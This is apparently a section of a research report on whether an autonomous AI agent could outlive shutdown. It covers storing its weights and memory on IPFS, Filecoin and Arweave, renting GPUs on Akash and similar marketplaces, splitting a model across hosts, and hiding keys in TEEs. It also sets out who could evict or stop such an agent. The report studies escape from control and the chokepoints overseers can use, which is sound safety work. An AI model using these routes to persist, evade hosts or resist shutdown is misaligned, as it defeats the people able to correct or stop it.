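Most people open IPFS files through a gateway, as they do with .eth names, rather than running IPFS software. In 2021, Protocol Labs began publishing a denylist called Bad Bits for gateways to use. Anyone can email a complaint about a file, and if the company's moderators accept it, they add the file to the list. The list contains hashes of CIDs so that it doesn't serve as a directory of harmful files. This protection is fairly weak. Sokoto and colleagues identified 99.98% of the list's more than 410,000 entries by hashing the CIDs they had seen in IPFS traffic and comparing the results with the list.

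The researchers combined the list with CIDs from anti-phishing services and could download 368,762 of the files. About 88% of these were listed for copyright reasons, including many academic books and papers that shadow libraries had moved to IPFS. About 5.8% were parts of phishing sites, and about 0.06% were terrorist material.

Protocol Labs usually handled complaints within a day. It declined to block most of the reported files, because copyright agencies sent long lists without checking them. The files it did add to its denylist had been on IPFS for an average of 713 days by then, mostly because nobody had complained sooner. An encrypted backup of an agent's memory might never attract a complaint, since nobody without the key could tell what it was.

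Gateways don't have to use the list. In January 2024, the researchers requested samples of listed files from 431 gateways. Protocol Labs' gateways blocked nearly all of the files, while those run by large content delivery companies, such as Cloudflare, blocked about 18%. web3.storage's *Badbits and Goodbits CSP in w3link* explains that most gateways avoid moderating content as far as possible, with the Bad Bits list as an exception.

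The list also blocks particular fingerprints, and the same content can have more than one. When Sokoto and colleagues republished blocked phishing files under new fingerprints, 56 of the 57 gateways that had blocked any of them served the new versions. Google's Safe Browsing list has the opposite problem of blocking whole gateways. It blocked 56 gateways, 95% of which were already offline, and let through every harmful file on the gateways it didn't block.

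*Blocklist governance* reports that gateway operators complain it is unclear who decides what goes on the Bad Bits list and how to appeal. A proposal called *Decentralize BadBits* would replace the single list with a shared network of claims about files.

Blocking a file at a gateway does not delete the copies that hosts store. People who run their own IPFS node can still fetch it, because Kubo, the main IPFS program, comes with no denylist turned on, according to its documentation. The documentation also warns that blocking bad files one at a time becomes "whack-a-mole" and advises gateways that serve a known set of files to allow only those.

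Sokoto and colleagues checked how many copies of files on the Bad Bits list remained between late 2023 and early 2024. Fewer than 0.1% of the files they found had only one host over the whole period. By the end, most had five to ten hosts in a separate index that helps people find IPFS files faster, though some of those entries may have been out of date. The files were spread very unevenly across hosts, and one host advertised more than 63% of the list. Taking it offline would have removed many copies, but few files would have disappeared completely.

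Files also disappeared for other reasons. Half of the files that both appeared and vanished during the study lasted about two days or less, and the researchers suspect that most of these losses were unrelated to takedowns. The typical lifetime was probably longer, because the calculation left out the roughly 40% of files that were already there at the start or still there at the end.

### Hiding a file with fake nodes

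Someone can also use a Sybil attack to make an IPFS file hard to find, as Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues showed in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023). The attacker needs no help from the file's hosts or any gateway.

A node's ID is a hash of its public key, so an attacker can keep generating keys until some of the resulting IDs are closer to the file's CID than any honest node's. The attacker's fake nodes then become the file's resolvers. They discard new provider records and give downloaders an empty answer.

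With 25,000 honest nodes spread evenly, the closest one is on average about 1/25,000 of the whole ID range away from the CID. A random ID has about that chance of being closer, so finding 45 of them takes roughly

$$45\times25{,}000\approx1.1\text{ million}$$

attempts, which is easy for a computer. In tests on the live network, 45 fake nodes hid a file with 99% probability. The researchers used only random files that they had published themselves. One small machine was enough, and the attack cost about $4 on Amazon's cloud.

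The attack can take up to 48 hours to work, because honest nodes keep their old records until those records expire. It also lasts only while the fake nodes are running. The file stays on its host's disk, and anyone who knows the host's address or is already connected to the host can still download the file. An agent's copies could continue to exchange files if they kept a list of each other's addresses, but someone trying to revive the agent with only a CID would not find its files.

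Sridhar and colleagues also designed a defence. Honest nodes have random IDs, so the 20 nodes nearest to a CID should be at fairly predictable distances from it. A cluster of fake nodes will be much closer than expected. The defence estimates the network's size from how densely nodes are packed around random points, calculates the expected distances, and raises an alarm if the actual distances differ too much. In live tests, it caught 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm 4% of the time.

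After an alarm, a node contacts every node in a region large enough to contain about 20 honest ones, instead of only the nearest 20 nodes. In a network of 25,000 nodes, that region is 0.08% of the ID range. The attacker can't remove the honest nodes by adding fake ones there. This restored access in all the attacks that the defence detected, and a false alarm causes only some extra messages. The researchers reported the weakness to Protocol Labs in 2021, and in 2023 they expected the next software release to include the defence.

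### Filecoin: a provider can keep a file but not serve it

IPFS gives people no reason to keep backups of a stranger's data, but Filecoin pays them to do so. According to Filecoin's documentation, anyone can offer or buy storage, and providers lock up money as collateral. They must regularly prove that they still have the data, and the network destroys their collateral if they repeatedly fail.

Filecoin's original storage contracts have a fixed end date. In March 2026, Filecoin introduced a simpler service, Onchain Cloud, that charges by the month. According to Filecoin (2026), each upload goes to two independent providers, who must prove every 24 hours that they still have the file, and payments stop if the proofs stop. Filecoin promotes the service to AI agents in particular, since they can pay without a credit card or an account. The service was still small, with about 49 tebibytes (54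 terabytes) of data and 81 paying wallets.

A Filecoin provider can refuse a file. Filecoin's *Using filters for storage and retrieval deals* explains that providers can run their own program on each proposed contract and reject any they don't want. They can also use other companies' content-policy software, according to Filecoin's *Deal filters*. One provider's refusal has little effect if others will take the file.

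Removing a file later is more expensive for the provider. In *Spec for content policy implementation*, a proposal to Filecoin's developers, ianjdarrow writes that a provider who deletes illegal content can no longer prove possession of it and so loses some collateral. ianjdarrow adds that providers discover most bad content only after storing it.

But a provider can keep the file, continue to prove it is stored, and refuse to send it to anyone, because the filters for downloads and storage are separate. An agent could pay for years for a backup it couldn't get back. Onchain Cloud tests whether providers deliver files and removes providers that succeed less than 95% of the time. However, these tests use artificial traffic, so a provider that refused to deliver only one customer's file could still pass.

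The choice of providers is also a chokepoint in the network. ProbeLab's *Approval Criteria* describes how a working group decides which providers the official Onchain Cloud contracts may use by default. If the group required these providers to apply a denylist, an agent using the default service would have to store any listed content elsewhere.

Two copies are also not many for an agent that has stopped running. The March announcement listed automatic replacement of lost copies as a future feature. Suppose that each provider has a 10% chance of shutting down every year, independently of the other, and that nobody orders a new copy. After five years, the chance that both are gone is

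$$(1-0.9^5)^2\approx0.17$$

or about one in six, even if the agent left plenty of money to pay them.

### Arweave: one payment for indefinite storage

Arweave is meant to keep storing data after the customer is no longer around to pay. Permaweb Journal puts the price at about $16,000 per terabyte, with roughly 5% going immediately to the miners who run Arweave's nodes and 95% going into an endowment that pays them over time. At Amazon's price of $276 per terabyte per year, $16,000 would pay for 58 years of storage.

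Arweave's calculation assumes that storage will keep getting cheaper, by about 0.5% a year according to DEXTools' *What Is Arweave?*. If storing a file costs $c$ in the first year, the total cost forever is

$$c+0.995c+0.995^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{0.005}=200c$$

so the endowment needs 200 times the first year's cost. For one terabyte, it receives about $15,200, which allows $76 for the first year. Split among 20 copies, that is about $0.32 per copy each month, which is within the $0.25 to $1 that Permaweb Journal gives for miners' actual pay.

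DEXTools reports that disk prices have historically fallen by 30% to 40% a year, so assuming 0.5% seems cautious. The currency is a bigger risk, because customers pay in Arweave's own token, AR, and the endowment holds AR too. If the token lost 99% of its value, the $15,200 would shrink to $152, enough for two years at the original cost.

No Arweave miner has a contract to keep a particular file. Miners earn AR by proving that they can read randomly chosen old data, so those who store more have more chances to earn. Miners also don't distribute new files for the customer. According to Arweave's *Motivation*, the uploader has to send a file to miners, or use a gateway, until satisfied that there are enough copies.

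Miners can also refuse files. Arweave's *Transaction Blacklist* advises them to use a content policy to protect themselves from material that may be illegal in their country, and Arweave's team offers a ready-made list. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) confirms that each operator decides whether to use it. One British company, Minimum Spanning Technologies, develops the network's software, but Blockworks found no public evidence that it has special powers over the network.

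Arweave's documents are inconsistent about what these policies do. *Motivation* describes them as affecting only what a node serves, not permanence, while *Transaction Blacklist* describes them as a way to choose what to store. If operators can choose what to store and all used the same list, a file on it would disappear, leaving only the record of its upload on the blockchain. The promise of permanent storage therefore seems to depend on at least some miners making different choices.

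Keeping a file off Arweave is easier than removing it later. According to Crypto Valley Journal, a miner has a reason to reject an upload that most other miners would reject, because the others would ignore the block containing it. Arweave also has gateways, which index only content that fits their own policies. Users can't find a file through a gateway that leaves it out, even though miners still have it.

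### What an agent's files would cost

An agent's memory and settings might take up 10 megabytes, and *Kimi K3*'s weights take up 1.4 terabytes. FilOz's *Storage Costs* gives Onchain Cloud's monthly price for each set of data as

$$\frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{TiB}}\times\$2.50+\$0.024$$

plus a few cents to set it up. The estimates below assume that each of the two copies counts as its own set. They use Permaweb Journal's price for Arweave, which changes with the value of AR. ArDrive's *What currencies or cryptocurrencies can I use to upload* gives a somewhat lower price of about a cent per megabyte.

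| | Saved state (10 MB) | *Kimi K3* weights (1.4 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Filecoin, two copies | About $0.05 a month | About $6.40 a month |
| Arweave | About $0.16 once | About $22,400 once |
| IPFS on the agent's own server | No fee | No fee, but the server needs the disk space |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | About 1 second | About 31 hours |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | Under 1 second | About 3 hours |

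These are the shortest possible download times at each speed, and they exclude the time needed to find the file. Arweave could be much slower for large files because it pays miners for storage, not bandwidth. Filecoin offers faster delivery for up to $14 per TiB, or about $18 for the whole model.

Storing the weights on Arweave would cost as much as storing them on Filecoin for almost 290 years, so an agent would have little reason to use Arweave for them, especially while other people offer the same weights for free. The agent's memory is cheap to store on either network. *Paying for Uploads* describes a company-run service that accepts Arweave uploads from any wallet, requires no account, takes a fee out of each payment, and allows a total of 10 mebibytes of small files for free. But the memory keeps changing, and saving all of it to Arweave every day would cost about $58 a year. The agent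 could not delete the old versions, so anyone who later obtained the encryption key could read its whole history.

Everyone who downloads *Kimi K3* gets the same weights, so a denylist could easily target them, though it would not remove copies people already had. The agent's memory would be harder to recognize, but if investigators found its CID on a seized machine, they might need to persuade only two Filecoin providers to stop serving it.

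Even if every file survived, the agent would not be running. A person or program with the encryption key would have to notice that it had stopped, rent a server and restart it. Another copy of the agent could do this, but if every copy had stopped, a person or some other program would have to.

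## Decentralized GPU marketplaces since 2018: who can evict a workload

To restart the agent, somebody has to rent a server with graphics processors (GPUs), which do a model's calculations far faster than ordinary processors. A cloud company could refuse the order. Since 2018, when Golem opened its marketplace for spare computing power, several networks have let people rent machines from strangers and pay in cryptocurrency instead. One of them, Akash, has documentation detailed enough to follow a customer's program from the first order to when it stops.

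### How a program gets onto an Akash machine

To start a copy of itself on Akash, an agent would first post a deployment on Akash's blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. This request lists the processors, memory and storage the agent needs and the most it will pay. The agent also deposits at least about $5 in an escrow account, which holds the money until the provider earns it.

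The deployment opens an order that lasts about five minutes. Providers, the people and companies with machines to rent, run software that bids on orders automatically. Most bids arrive within two minutes. The agent accepts one, and the blockchain records a lease, a contract in which the provider agrees to run the agent's program for payment.

The agent waits until then to send the provider a manifest, a file that names the software to run and its settings. The provider's machine downloads the software and starts it in a container, which separates it from other customers' programs. This usually takes less than a minute.

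Providers have therefore had to bid without knowing what they would run. Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management*, an older guide, calls this a "core problem" for providers who want to keep out particular programs. The technical documentation is clear that the manifest goes straight to the provider, although Akash's *Architectural Overview* describes it as a public document on the blockchain.

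Once the manifest arrives, the provider can read it, including any passwords in its settings. An agent that put its wallet's private key there would reveal the key to the provider. Akash began offering encrypted workloads in 2026, though Simplify's *Akash Network* describes the tools for verifying that protection as still in development.

An Akash lease is public and names both the customer's account and the provider's, so anyone who knows the agent's account can look up its provider. In the Tor cases, police who had followed a payment still needed a company's records to connect the wallet to a machine. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, providers can also publish their city and data centre, because customers want to know where their programs will run. The program's web address is normally on the provider's domain, so an agent that moved to another provider would need a new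 address.

The escrow account pays the provider with every new block, about every six seconds. At one cent per block, the machine costs $6 an hour and the minimum deposit lasts 50 minutes. Customers used to pay in a version of the stablecoin USDC. Since March 23, 2026, they have paid in ACT, a credit worth one dollar, which they get by destroying Akash's own token, AKT (TokenPost, *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*). An agent that already has AKT can therefore pay without a bank or a stablecoin company.

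### Four ways a program stops

The simplest way to lose a workload on Akash is for its escrow account to run out of money. The lease then ends and the container stops immediately. Akash sends no warning, and the customer has to create a new deployment to continue.

The customer can also close the deployment at any time and get the unspent money back.

On Akash, a provider can end a lease by closing its bid. According to Akash Network's *Lease Management*, the provider chooses one of four reasons: an unstable program or machine, planned decommissioning, a customer who never sent a manifest, or "unspecified". None of these refers to abuse or a court order, so nobody can tell from the blockchain how many providers evicted customers because of what they were running. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024), a proposal completed in June 2026, lets customers see the reason.

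After the provider closes its bid, Akash pauses the deployment and doesn't look for a new host. The customer has to sign another transaction to reopen bidding. If the evicted container held the only copy of the agent and its private key, nobody could sign it. The remaining deposit might be stuck too. *Deployments & Lifecycle* says the money returns to the customer when a provider closes the lease, but according to the older guide, which is more specific, it stays in escrow until the customer closes the deployment, which the provider has no right to do.

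Another program could watch for evictions and order a replacement. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* describes one called AkashGuard, which a team built at a San Francisco hackathon in February 2026. It checks a customer's services every 30 seconds and asks a language model to diagnose any failure. If the model is more than 70% confident, AkashGuard closes the deployment, opens a new one and accepts a bid without human involvement. The team built it for maintenance, but it would do the same after an eviction if it was running somewhere else and still had money.

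The fourth way happens off the blockchain. The provider controls the machine, so it can stop the container, disconnect the network or cut the power. The lease may then stay active, and the escrow account keeps paying, even though nothing is running. The older guide calls this a "dangling deployment" and attributes it to communication errors, but a deliberate shutdown would leave the same record. Akash advises customers to close the lease and move if their provider doesn't respond within 24 hours. In that time, a machine at $6 an hour costs them $144.

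### The notice period added in June 2026

Until 2026, providers on Akash Network could close a lease without warning. *Resource Reclamation* (AEP-82), a rule change completed on June 11, 2026, lets customers and providers agree on a notice period of one hour to 30 days.

A customer who wants notice before eviction puts the minimum period in the order, and the blockchain rejects bids that offer less. The winning bid's period becomes part of the lease. To evict the customer, the provider must send a message that starts the notice period, then wait for it to end. The blockchain rejects any earlier attempt by the provider to close the lease. The customer can leave at any time and pays the full price until it does. If its money runs out, the lease ends immediately.

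A day's notice would give an agent time to rent a new machine, copy everything and check that it worked, since even *Kimi K3* takes only about three hours to download on a fast connection. With only one hour, the agent would need a host that already had the weights.

But few customers may get any notice. According to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, providers don't offer it by default. Version 0.1.1 of the new command-line tool for providers also had no command for starting the notice period, so a provider that had agreed to one and had no other way to start it could not end the lease through the blockchain.

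The provider could still end the program, because the blockchain can reject a transaction but can't keep a computer switched on. A provider that had promised 30 days' notice and then found the agent attacking other computers could stop the container immediately. It would continue to earn money until the customer closed the lease.

AEP-82 includes no fine for a provider that fails to give the promised notice. Akash providers put down a deposit for each bid, but they get it back when the bid closes, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*. A provider that broke its promise would therefore risk mainly its reputation, whereas Filecoin providers lose collateral if they delete a file they were paid to store. As a result, the notice period helps customers whose provider is planning maintenance much more than those whose provider wants to evict them.

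### What providers and companies refuse to run

A script in the older guide is the clearest sign that Akash providers evict customers for what they run. Every five minutes, it reads the manifests on the provider's machines and closes the leases of programs on a list. The guide's two examples are PacketStream and Traffmonetizer, which pay people to let strangers send internet traffic through their connections. A provider that hosted them could receive complaints about the strangers' traffic.

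The guide doesn't mention how many providers used the script or how many leases they closed. The script catches only programs the provider already knows by name. Akash Network's *Operations* still lists blocking particular programs as an everyday task for providers. The newer lease instructions warn against automating evictions without exact rules and a test run.

Akash providers may get a better tool for screening workloads. *Provider Content Moderation* (AEP-38; Murty, 2024) proposes a shared database of offensive applications, sorted by region, and software that checks customers' programs against it. The proposal is meant to protect providers' companies and brands, and each provider could edit the list to suit itself. AEP-38 was still a draft when Akash last updated it in July 2025, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

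Such a database could make evictions much more effective. If most Akash providers kept its default settings, adding an agent to it could block that agent from most of the network at once.

The company behind Akash, Overclock Labs, has more direct control over Homenode, which lets people rent out the GPUs in their home computers. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) require these providers to give a name and an email address, and exclude anyone from certain sanctioned places. Providers may not use the service for illegal activities or malicious code, or help anyone else to do so. The company can remove a machine without notice. Either the GPU's owner or Overclock Labs could therefore evict an agent running on a home GPU.

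AkashChat is a chat service that runs on Akash's machines. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid AkashChat users to generate malware and allow the service to close their accounts. But an agent that sends its order directly to the blockchain and runs its own model has no AkashChat account, so this penalty does not affect it.

### Who else can switch a program off

The owner of a machine can stop a program on any of these marketplaces. They differ in whether somebody else can do it too.

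| Marketplace | How a customer gets a machine | Who could refuse besides the machine's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Providers bid for the job through a blockchain | Nobody under the current rules, though a vote could change them |
| Golem | The customer's software negotiates with the owners' software | No central scheduler |
| Nosana | A queue on the Solana blockchain matches jobs with machines | The project, which controls which machines may join some queues |
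| Render | The network's own system assigns 3D scenes to approved machines | Whoever runs that system |
| io.net | Through the company's platform | The company |
| Aethir | By filling out a form | The company |
| TensorDock | Through an account with the company | The company, under rules that also bind the owners |

Votes can change Akash's rules. In March 2026, 99.7% of the votes cast approved a new payment system, according to TokenPost, and the same process could in principle produce a rule against a particular customer. Passing such a rule would take far longer than asking the provider to stop the container, so it would make sense only against an agent that kept finding new providers.

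TensorDock is an ordinary company that rents out other people's machines. Its acceptable use policy covers both customers and hosts. CUDO Compute, a similar company, may end service to customers who break its rules. Either company could remove an agent from every machine on its platform with one decision.

Aethir and io.net are closer to these companies than the word "decentralized" suggests. Nanos, Nishball and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research company that tests and rates GPU clouds, found in *Aethir* that customers had to submit a form before renting a machine, so Aethir can turn them down. In *Ai Infrastructure Compute*, the IO.NET Team (2026) presents its Agent Cloud as a way for agents to rent machines without a human signing up or passing identity checks, though io.net could still block a customer afterwards.

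Some machines on these marketplaces sit in the data centres of commercial cloud companies, which can also evict a workload. SemiAnalysis tried GPU.net, another decentralized marketplace, and traced one machine to NexGen Cloud's data centre in Montreal and another to Sharon AI's in Melbourne. If either company received a court order, it could shut the machine down without consulting GPU.net or the customer.

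Machines owned by hobbyists avoid this problem but have others. Clore's hosts are mostly hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners. In *Clore*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report difficulty signing up for an account and doubt that the service is secure or reliable enough. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts Akash, Aethir and Clore in its lowest group, "Underperforming", and two company-run marketplaces, Vast.ai and Runpod, one group higher.

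### How many GPUs are really for rent

An agent's chances of finding another host depend on how many suitable machines there are, and marketplaces' own counts can be badly wrong. In April 2024, io.net was about to launch a token and planned to reward people who supplied GPUs, and people responded by faking them. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, as saying that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect.

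Shadid's team at io.net spent several days identifying and blocking fake nodes. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently listed more than half a million nodes. Tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but people had cheated on the tests too, and the final count was about 12,000. At most 2.4% of the original nodes were real GPUs that a customer could use. The clean-up also showed that io.net could centrally remove machines from its network.

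Akash Network's numbers are much smaller and have changed a lot. Its public dashboard listed 645 GPUs from 73 providers in late 2024, with 427 in use. A later company report claimed more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed" and an average of 60% in use. But TokenPost's summary of a study by the research firm Messari gives an average of 334 GPUs for the first quarter of 2026, down 57.5% from the previous quarter, with 84 in use. The summary puts the share in use at 33.7%, but 84 is 25% of 334, so the figures can't all measure the same thing. AMBCrypto found 217 GPUs available and 61 active providers later in 2026.

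These counts may be compatible, because the network may have grown and then shrunk, and "deployed" could include machines that had already left. The recent figures matter more for an agent looking for a host, and they suggest a few hundred GPUs of all kinds.

Even a listed GPU may not be available. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they tried and failed to rent an H200, one of the Nvidia processors that data centres use for large models, and the older H100. They then asked for a 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. This was one test, and another user might have succeeded on a different day, but an agent that had just lost its host would depend on what was available that day.

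Ordinary clouds were also short of GPUs in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers its researchers asked had sold out of H100s and H200s, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When GPUs are this scarce, a provider can easily replace an unwanted customer, so it loses little revenue by evicting an agent.

Most of Akash's business is small. Customers started 43,540 leases in the first quarter of 2026, or about 484 a day, and an average of 583 were active at any time. If those rates were fairly steady, the average lease lasted

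$$\frac{583}{484}\approx1.2\text{ days}$$

Total lease revenue was $253,250, or about $2,800 a day for the whole network and less than $5 a day for each active lease. An agent running a large model for months would be a very unusual customer.

### What it would cost to run a large model

Open models are good enough that an agent might well use one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

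*Kimi K3*, an earlier version, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory for its weights, plus working memory for the text it is processing. If the working memory adds 20%, the total is 1.68 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 21 of them. Data centres usually install H100s eight to a server, so running the model means renting three servers, with 24 H100s in total.

Prices on Akash change with each auction. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained*, from a payments company, gives about $1.40 an hour for an H100, compared with $4.33 at Amazon. At the lower price, the model would cost

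$$24\times24\times\$1.40\approx\$806\text{ a day}$$

or about $24,000 a month. At Amazon's price, it would cost nearly $2,500 a day. The Akash figure may well be too low, since the shortage has made H100s hard to find at any price.

Storing the same weights on Filecoin costs about $6.40 a month, so running the model costs almost 4,000 times as much as storing it. The agent would have to earn enough to cover the running cost every month, and a few weeks of low income could stop it without anyone deciding to evict it.

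The agent would also be easy to notice, because its $806 a day would equal 29% of what all of Akash's customers together were paying in early 2026. It would need one provider with 24 H100s free at the same time, on a network where testers couldn't rent even one H100. If only two or three providers had that many, they could keep the agent off Akash by all refusing it.

Smaller models can run on a single GPU. Llama 3.3, which AkashGuard uses, has 70 billion weights. At half a byte per weight and with the same allowance for working memory, it needs 42 gigabytes and fits on one H100, for about $34 a day. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 18 gigabytes and fits on one 4090, which has 24. Many more providers could host such an agent, but it would be less capable and might find it harder to earn its rent.

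An agent could also share the cost of a large model by buying answers from a company that serves many customers. One such company, AkashML, runs open models on Akash's machines. According to Javed, in early 2026 it was processing 1.7 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model answers. Buying answers this way would be far cheaper than renting 24 H100s for one agent, but AkashML or OpenRouter could then refuse to serve the agent.

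### Why splitting a model among strangers is slow

If no single provider has enough GPUs, an agent could try to spread the model over many small providers. Homenode, for example, accepts the 4090, and 70 of those cards have 1.68 terabytes of memory in total.

A program called Petals showed that volunteers can run a large language model together. The model processes text through a series of layers, and each volunteer's computer runs a few of them, then sends its results to the next computer. The last computer produces the next token. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on gaming GPUs at about one token per second, or nearly 17 minutes for a 1,000-token answer.

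The delay comes mostly from the distance between the computers. The results they pass on are small, but the model can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one, so each token has to travel through all the computers in turn. If there are $k$ of them and each handover takes $d$ seconds, a token takes at least $kd$ seconds. With 70 homes and a delay of 0.05 seconds between them, that is

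$$70\times0.05=3.5\text{ seconds}$$

per token, or almost an hour for the same 1,000-token answer. Inside a data centre, handovers between servers take a tiny fraction of that time.

Choosing homes close to each other would shorten the delay. A small, fast model could also predict the next few tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. With either method, data would still have to pass through every computer. The delay matters less for an agent that works on many tasks at once, because the computers at the start of the chain can begin one task while those at the end finish another. Running 70 slow conversations this way could keep all 70 GPUs fairly busy.

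Home computers also go offline. If each of the 70 is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available only

$$0.99^{70}\approx49\%$$

of the time. Petals can switch to another volunteer who has the same layers. With two computers for every part of the model, the figure rises to about 99.3%, but the agent then has to rent 140 GPUs.

Splitting the model also makes the agent harder for any one owner to evict. If a second owner held a spare of each part, no single owner could stop the agent, and an owner who ran only one part might have little idea what the agent was doing. But the agent would stop if both owners of any one part refused to run it and nobody replaced them, even if the other 138 owners were willing to continue.

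## Confidential computing since 2020: hosts that cannot see what they run

A computer's owner learns little about an agent by running one seventieth of the model it uses, but an owner who runs the whole agent can normally read its memory and copy its private key. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. AMD described SEV-SNP, its main TEE for servers, in 2020. Intel has SGX, which protects part of a program, and the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one with others).

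Cloud companies rent out such machines to customers with sensitive data. Blockchain networks such as Phala, Oasis and Secret Network also use them, and some advertise them as a place to run AI agents that need to keep secrets from their hosts.

### From encrypted memory to released keys

When an agent runs on a server with TDX, the processor encrypts everything the agent's virtual machine writes to memory and stops the server owner's software from reading the unencrypted data.

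The processor also records which software is running. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe how this works in dstack, Phala's open-source system for running programs in TEEs. Each piece of software takes a hash of the next piece before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the agent's own program. The processor keeps these hashes, known as measurements, in special registers. According to zkSecurity, which audited dstack, software can add to a register but each addition depends on what was there before. In simplified form, adding a measurement $m$ gives

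$$R_{\text{new}}=\text{hash}(R_{\text{old}},\,m)$$

so changing any piece of software changes the final value.

Through remote attestation, another computer can then request a report of these values, signed with a key that leads back to Intel's certificates. The report proves which files started, but not that they match the developer's published source code. To check the match, somebody has to rebuild the program from that code and compare the hashes.

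The agent starts without any secrets. It sends its report to a key service, which runs in its own TEEs. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it sends the agent its keys over an encrypted connection. If a host altered the program to reveal the agent's private key, the measurements would change and the service would withhold the keys.

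Early TEEs didn't cover GPUs, but NVIDIA's H100 has this protection. NVIDIA's *Exploring the Case of Super Protocol with Self-Sovereign AI* explains that the H100 encrypts and signs the data it exchanges with the main processor, while firewalls block other access by its owner. The GPU also signs its own report, which the customer receives with the main processor's. An agent running *Kimi K3* would need this protection on all 24 of its H100s and on the three servers that house them.

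### How an agent gets its keys back on another machine

An SGX program normally encrypts its stored data with a key that the processor derives from a secret inside the chip. No other chip can produce that key, so the data is lost if the host throws the machine away. In dstack, the key service derives the keys instead, from a root key and an identifier for the program:

$$K_{\text{agent}}=f(K_{\text{root}},\ \text{program ID})$$

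The function $f$ always gives the same result for the same inputs. A second machine running the approved program therefore gets the same keys, and can decrypt the agent's backup and spend from its wallet.

Super Protocol, the marketplace that NVIDIA describes, orders the second machine automatically when the first goes offline.

A dishonest host could start the agent from an old backup, making it forget a payment and pay again. Zhou and colleagues suggest saving a counter that goes up with every important change, so that the program can reject a backup whose count is too low. A new machine would have to learn the latest count from somewhere the host couldn't tamper with, such as a blockchain.

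The root key also has to survive. Zhou and colleagues built one version of the key service in which every server has a full copy, and another in which each server has only a share and a minimum number of them must cooperate. Suppose there are ten servers, each with a 5% chance of a break-in and a 20% chance of shutting down for good, independently of the others. With full copies, a thief needs only one server, and the chance of theft is

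$$1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$$

while the chance of losing every copy is about one in ten million. If any five shares are enough to rebuild the key, the chance of theft falls to about 0.006%, but the chance of losing the key rises to about 0.6%.

Splitting the root key doesn't protect the agent's own keys. Every machine that runs a copy of the agent holds those keys in memory, so each extra copy gives a thief another machine to attack.

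### What a blind host can still see and do

Unlike an ordinary Akash provider, a host with a TEE can't read the agent's conversations, memory or keys, which makes it much harder for the host to refuse an agent because of what the agent is doing. Hu and Rong write that such a host "literally cannot know" what it is running.

Phala can see which software a customer has chosen, but not what an agent does with it. The sample code in Phala's guide to its key service shows the customer sending the company a file that lists the program's software and settings. A host could also use attestation to screen customers, by accepting only those who prove they are running a program it has approved.

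The host can still see how much data the machine sends, how much power it uses and which account pays for it. A TEE may protect an agent's money from its host, but it can't keep the agent running if the host switches the machine off.

### Who can withhold the keys: the case of Chipotle

Hu and Rong write that once agents like Spore.fun's launch on Phala's machines, even their developers can't stop them. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* promises that "no one can access the keys" in its system, but also mentions a process for approving upgrades. Whoever controls that process might approve a program that reveals the keys.

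The documentation for Chipotle, a program that Lit Protocol runs on Phala's network, is detailed enough to test such claims. Chipotle isn't an AI agent, but an agent could use the same key service. Lit Protocol says the service has "no central authority" because only smart contracts can authorize the release of keys, but people control both contracts.

One contract lists the versions of Chipotle that may receive keys. A group of Lit's signers controls it, and several of them must approve any change. The other contract, shared by all programs using the service, lists approved operating systems and key servers. A separate group controlled by Phala manages it. Phala writes that "there is no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle", but the same document describes the shared contract as operated by Phala and containing a list of approved operating systems.

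Either group could therefore stop Chipotle from getting its keys. Zhou and colleagues, who work at Phala, write that the shared contract controls a program's "complete lifecycle". Lit's signers could probably also take the keys by approving a new version of Chipotle that revealed them. Anyone watching the blockchain would see the approval, but might not realize what the new version did.

Neither group can switch off a running machine. The key service checks the lists when a program starts, and a program that already has its keys can keep using them. Withdrawing approval therefore takes effect only when the program restarts or tries to move. Ending an agent that has only one copy would take both its host, to stop the current machine, and the key service, to prevent a replacement.

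The key service might act quickly, since by default a single administrator can change a contract immediately, according to Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*. It might act more slowly for important programs, for which Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organizations and a delay of 24 to 72 hours that the signers can't skip even in an emergency. During the delay, an agent could still start on new machines.

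A creator who wanted to give up control could transfer a program's contract to another contract that nobody can operate. Signers like Lit's would then have no control over the program, but Phala's group would still control the shared contract, and nobody could approve a repair if the program had a security flaw. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* presents "immortality" as a goal for agents, but even it says that "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system".

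### How researchers broke into TEEs in 2025 and 2026

A key service can protect an agent only if attackers cannot extract the processors' secrets. Since September 2025, researchers have published several attacks on these processors. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. DDR4 is the older type of memory in these servers, and DDR5 is the current one.

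| Attack | Technology affected | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access and equipment costing under $50 | Broke the protection against tampering with memory |
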